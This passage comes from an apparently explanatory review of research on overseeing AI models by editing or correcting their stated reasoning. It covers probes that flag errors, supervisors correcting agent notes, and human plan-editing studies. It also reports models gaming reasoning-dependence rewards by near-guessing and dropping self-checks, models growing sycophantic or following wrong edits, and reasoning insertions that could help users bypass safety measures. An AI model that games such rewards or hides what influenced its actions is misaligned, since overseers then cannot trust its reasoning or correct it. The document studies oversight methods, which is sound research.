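| The answer changes, but not to the one the edit implies | The edit can disturb the answer | Whether the model used the meaning of the text |
| The answer changes to the one the edit implies | The model can work from the edited claim | Whether it relied on the original claim, and what else influenced it |
| The answer stays the same | The edit wasn't enough to change the answer | Whether the model corrected it, had another route or never used the step |
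| Patching a step's activations produces the predicted answer | Information stored at that step can determine the answer | Whether the text describes all the important information |
| Unlearning a step changes the answer | The answer probably relied on the knowledge in that step | Whether writing the step made any difference |
| The model doesn't mention a known influence | Its explanation is incomplete | Whether its reasoning carried the influence anyway |

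In the file-lock experiments, swapping an agent's entire reasoning often changed its command, but changing only the statement about the lock almost never did. The effect of the full swap is good evidence that the command depended on the reasoning text. It doesn't show that the agent left a file alone because it had stated in its reasoning that the file was locked, or that the agent would give the real reason if asked.

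## Can correcting stated beliefs serve as a tool of oversight?

Correcting stated beliefs can serve as oversight if four conditions hold. The wrong claim has to appear in what the model writes, the overseer has to know the right one, the model has to act on the correction, and the correction must cause few other problems. Most of the experiments on edited reasoning tested the third condition, and the researchers already knew the right answers.

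The losses at each stage compound. Suppose 80% of an agent's errors appear as a false statement in its notes, a supervisor spots the statement and knows the truth in 70% of those cases, and the agent acts on 60% of the corrections. The corrections then fix 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, of the errors. The share of errors that appear in the notes could be much lower than 80%, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment with hidden hints.

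### Reading, correcting and stopping

Suppose the agent that archives log files is about to move a locked file because its notes list the file as unlocked. A supervisor could treat the incorrect note as a warning, correct it, or block the command.

Reading the notes is useful if they help predict what the agent will do, even if they don't influence its actions. Blocking the command works whatever produced it, but the supervisor has to recognise that the command is wrong, and the agent may repeat the mistake later. Correcting the note requires more, because the supervisor has to know the file's true state and the note has to affect the command. But the agent may then choose the right action itself, and may also get later commands right when they depend on the same fact.

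After their triage study, Basu and colleagues suggested using a probe only to flag likely errors for a person to review, not to steer the model. They note that under the EU's AI Act and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, people should be able to notice when a system goes wrong. They argue that regulators should ask for evidence that a tool helps people detect and correct errors, since seeing inside a model doesn't guarantee that people can do either.

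### The break-even point

Any method of correction will also spoil some cases that were right. Let p be the share of flagged cases that are real errors, c the rate at which the method fixes errors, and d the rate at which it breaks right cases. The net gain per flagged case is

p·c − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only when

p > d / (c + d)

In the triage study, this threshold is about 73% for concept steering and 20% for the truthfulness direction at its highest strength. Misses made up 64% of the hazards in the concept steering test, which is below the threshold, so steering did more harm than good. In the truthfulness direction test they made up 55%, well above the threshold, so that method had a net benefit.

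However, the researchers measured both rates only on messages that described real hazards, so the rates don't include false alarms. Only 12 of the 200 real patient messages described a hazard. Qwen missed nine of those and correctly treated 170 of the other 188 messages as benign. If the truthfulness direction worked as well on these messages as it did overall, it would fix about two of the nine misses. More than two new false alarms among those 170 messages, a rate of just over 1%, would then outnumber the fixes. A missed hazard is worse than a false alarm, though. If it is ten times as bad, the method could create about 20 false alarms before it did more harm than good.

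*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports results for a system that monitors a model's internal signals as it writes medical answers and starts a correction when they suggest an error. The report counts an error as mitigated if the answer is no longer an error, and as repaired only if the answer becomes safe. The table compares the two studies, using SingProbe's rates among the answers it flagged.

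| Method | Errors fixed (c) | Right cases broken (d) | Break-even share of errors (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 20% | 53% | 73% |
| Truthfulness direction | 24% | 6% | 20% |
| SingProbe, errors mitigated | 30% | 7% | 18% |
| SingProbe, errors repaired | 15% | 7% | 31% |

Across all answers, flagged or not, SingProbe mitigated 25% of errors and damaged 1.8% of safe answers. Together with the rates in the table, these figures imply that it flagged about 83% of errors and 27% of safe answers. If one answer in ten were wrong, only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be real errors. The system would then do more good than harm if mitigation counts as success, but not if only full repairs do.

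An overseer can raise p by flagging fewer cases, but this leaves more errors uncorrected. In a separate detection test in the same report, the detector caught 52% of harmful cases when false alarms were limited to 10%, but only 12% when they were limited to 1%.

### When people make the edits

Those rates come from automated methods. A person who edits a model's plan has to find the mistake first, and may see one where there is none. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an assistant on six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps before the assistant started on them, while others had to accept the plan as it was. The table shows how often the assistant achieved the right result when nobody intervened after the planning stage.

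| Task | Original plan | No editing | Editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% |
| Changing an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 98% | 92% |
| Planning a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% |

Only the differences for the currency and alarm tasks were statistically clear. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it never made the second. Participants could have fixed this by splitting the step, and the instructions explained the one-action rule, yet only about one in ten ended up with the right result. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and editing made it worse.

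Participants were also poor at recognising flawed plans. Among those who had to accept the plans as written, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. This is a problem for the first two conditions, because an overseer can see a plausible mistake without recognising it as a mistake.

He et al. also let some participants approve, comment on or replace each action as the assistant worked. This raised success on the trip task from 6% to 23%. The trip plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so correcting the plan could not have helped. Across all six tasks, though, intervening in the actions didn't reliably improve results either.

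The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models, and the participants were crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Professionals checking work in their own field would probably make better edits. But newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

In a smaller study, *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), 16 people could edit DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over their parents' finances. They used both ordinary text and a tree of topics that asked for their input at certain points. They rated their sense of control at 5.75 out of 7 with the tree and 4.19 with the text, but they rarely made edits unless the tree asked them to. One participant said of the text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Satisfaction with the final answers didn't differ significantly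 between the two versions. Since the dilemmas had no right answer, the study can't show whether edits fixed mistakes.

Better displays of a model's reasoning may help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants checked a model's solutions to maths problems and performed significantly better with interactive versions of its reasoning. They preferred a version that laid the reasoning out as a graph.

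*Co-CoT* (2025) proposes that a model number its steps, prompt the user for changes, and rewrite any steps affected by a change before it answers. Rewriting those steps would avoid the outdated plans that remained after edits in the file-lock experiments.

### Adding guidance to the reasoning

An overseer who can't identify a specific error can still add general guidance. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests this by inserting a sentence written in the model's voice, usually at the start of its reasoning. For example, if the user asks for an itinerary without commas, the inserted sentence is a reminder not to use commas.

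The researchers also tried the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Without it, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. The sentence raised the refusal rate by around 40 percentage points, and in the two larger models it lowered compliance with harmless requests by less than 2 points. By the break-even formula, adding the sentence to every request would improve more responses than it spoiled if at least 5% of the requests were harmful.

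That is a much lower threshold than for the triage methods. But the sentence makes the model more cautious in general rather than correcting a false belief. More detailed safety instructions led to more refusals of harmful requests but also less help with harmless ones.

Guidance also worked less well when given in the middle of the reasoning or near the end. The researchers suggest that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned along one path for long enough. An overseer who waits for a mistake may therefore step in too late for general guidance to help. Naming a specific action can still work at that point, as it did in the maze.

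Most providers of closed models don't allow such insertions. The researchers warn that allowing them could help malicious users get around safety measures, so providers would have to decide whose edits to accept.

### Following right edits and resisting wrong ones

A model that follows every edit will also follow mistaken ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Critical Training* that training can make a model more resistant to mistaken edits. They showed an agent pairs of actions, one from an expert and one proposed by the untrained model, and rewarded it for picking the expert's, regardless of how it reasoned.

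The researchers then tested the agent on 400 new pairs from simulated household tasks, inserting a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The untrained model followed this argument 81.75% of the time and the trained model 28.25%. The trained model picked the better action 50.75% of the time, compared with 2.25% for the untrained model. The bad argument still greatly reduced the trained model's accuracy, which was 86.5% when it reasoned freely.

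An overseer needs a model that resists wrong arguments and accepts good corrections. A model that had learned to distrust inserted text would also follow fewer wrong arguments, but it would reject good corrections too. The researchers inserted only wrong arguments, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model has better judgement or is just more stubborn. A useful follow-up would be to insert a sound argument for the better action in each of the 54 pairs that the trained model got wrong on its own.

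*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often colleagues' answers mislead models and how often they correct them. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answered again after seeing the answers of six invented colleagues. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the colleagues were divided. When all six were right, the models fixed 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the colleagues were divided.

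As with Somov et al.'s corrections, difficulty probably explains part of this difference. The invented colleagues also gave no reasons, which may have made it hard for a model to identify why it was wrong.

Models varied widely in how readily they changed their answers. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when all the colleagues were wrong and fixed 98.2% of its wrong ones when they were all right, so it followed them almost regardless of whether they were right. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and fixed 5.0%. Gemma would have looked safer in a test that used only wrong advice, while using only right advice would have made Qwen look more correctable.

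Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer mostly made them more likely to return to their first one, and didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Reflection cut harmful revisions from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also cut helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. With or without reflection, about 55% of the advice would have to be good for the models to make as many helpful revisions as harmful ones.

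Giving colleagues titles such as "team leader" made the models follow them more, by about the same amount whether the colleagues were right or wrong. An overseer who relied on a title to get corrections accepted would therefore also make the model more likely to follow their mistakes. The colleagues' views were openly labelled opinions in a conversation, and a model may respond differently to a change in its own notes.

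### Training a model to use its reasoning

Developers can also train a model to depend more on what it writes. Marcou and colleagues achieved this in concept bottleneck models by substituting true concepts during training. Preference training to do the same with checklists had mixed results. For free-form reasoning, an obvious approach is to turn an edit test into a reward, so that the model scores higher if its answer changes when someone cuts or falsifies its reasoning.

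Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *CRoS* how this can go wrong. They trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle, always rewarding right answers and sometimes adding a reward for answers that depended on the reasoning. Two of these extra rewards were based on deleting part of the reasoning. Models trained on them wrote an average of 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Fewer than a third of their reasoning texts explicitly derived the final answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that these models were closer to guessing, which makes an answer likely to change no matter which part of the reasoning is deleted.

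Another reward was based on inserting errors. A model can score well on this reward by not checking its work, and the share of texts with self-correction fell from 18% to 12%. In a number puzzle, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. A model like this might follow corrections more often, but it would also be less likely to catch its own mistakes or an overseer's.

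Yu and colleagues' alternative keeps every step but shuffles their order. With L as the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, they calculate

score = L(answer, given the original reasoning) − L(answer, given the shuffled reasoning)

and average the second term over two shuffles. Among right answers, those with higher scores earn more. The resulting model solved 46.8% of puzzles of kinds it hadn't trained on, compared with 41.8% for the model rewarded only for right answers. When a hint had changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, up from 20.2% before training.

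These results don't show that the model would act on a corrected step. A frozen copy of the original model produces the probabilities used in the score, so the reward measures whether the order of the steps affects that copy's probabilities. The trained model could write reasoning that scores well without relying on that reasoning more. The main tests measured accuracy, reasoning quality and whether the model acknowledged hints, none of which involves correcting a mistake.

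The trained model also became more sycophantic, which here means giving in to hints. Its sycophancy score rose from 0.106 to 0.218, the highest of all the models compared. It also became less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more vulnerable to whatever gets into that reasoning. If so, training a model to depend on its reasoning would strengthen the effect of an overseer's bad edits as well as the good ones.

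Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a more selective result in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* by rewarding the stated belief directly. In one of their puzzles, the model gets a fixed list of possible rules, sees groups of three numbers marked "yes" or "no", and lists the rules that are still possible. If 3, 8, 1 is marked "no", that rules out "the sum is greater than 10" but not "the numbers are in ascending order". If a later message corrects the mark to "yes", the model should bring back the first rule and drop the second.

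The reward is the number of rules that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B failed to update properly after a correction in 60% of these puzzles, counting a puzzle as failed if any of three attempts failed. Training reduced the failure rate to 8%. Training only on a different puzzle, about faults in electrical circuits, reduced it to 34%. Instructing the model to keep track of the evidence, without training it, raised the rate to 69%.

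The researchers also tested whether models changed their beliefs in response to irrelevant remarks, such as an authority figure's push for another conclusion. The training included no such remarks, but these failures still fell from 84% to 19% in the number puzzle. Averaged across both puzzles, two models and every kind of failure measured, training cut failure rates by 70.9%. Unlike reflection, training made the models more open to corrections and harder to distract.

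It's less clear that the models learned to recognise true corrections. In these puzzles, anything marked as a correction is true by definition, so a model could do well by learning which kind of message to trust. That would still be useful, because developers could give overseers a marked channel for corrections and train models to be more suspicious of other text. But it wouldn't protect a model from an overseer who was wrong. The tests also measured stated beliefs, and no later action depended on them. Xu and colleagues warn that outside such puzzles, a model trained this way might ignore legitimate feedback.

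### The case for correction

People often know a fact that a model is missing but don't know what the model should do about it. A nurse may know that a patient is allergic to penicillin but not which antibiotic would be the best alternative. If the nurse corrects the allergy entry and the model uses it, the model can choose another drug and adjust the dose. Blocking the first prescription would stop only that mistake, and retraining the model for one patient's allergy would be excessive. Other people can also easily inspect and undo a correction written in text.

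Developers can design a system to meet the third condition. In an original concept bottleneck model, or with Somov and colleagues' external tool, a correction reliably reaches the decision, and the main danger is that the person makes a wrong correction. Suppose each decision depends on one entry, and an expert fixes 90% of the wrong entries they check and spoils 2% of the right ones. Corrections then do more good than harm if just over 2% or more of the checked entries are wrong.

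Even a method that fixes a minority of errors can be worth using if those errors are serious and the side effects are mild. For example, fixing a quarter of missed emergencies would save lives if it didn't overwhelm doctors with false alarms. The results on belief tracking suggest that developers can train a model to be open to correction without making it gullible in every respect, at least where it's clear which messages count as evidence.

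### The case against

Correction is least likely to work in the cases that need it, and whatever misled the model may also mislead the overseer. Success rates measured on easier cases, or with correct answers copied from a dataset, will therefore make correction look better than it would be in practice. In a study by He and colleagues, participants were shown fairly simple plans and still trusted most of the flawed ones.

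An overseer who knows what the model should do can give it the right conclusion, replace the action themselves, or block the action and have the model start again. Correcting a premise is an indirect way to get the same result, and an unreliable one in the file-lock task. Correction has a clear advantage only when the overseer knows the fact but not the right action, as the nurse does, and the model can be relied on to work out the action.

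A failed correction can also hide the problem. If the agent's notes wrongly list a locked file as unlocked, anyone who reads them can see that it may move the file. Once a supervisor corrects the note, readers lose that warning, but the agent may move the file anyway. The notes are now weaker evidence of what the agent will do, because the supervisor wrote that line. The supervisor therefore still has to check the action, which takes up much of the time that a reliable correction would save.
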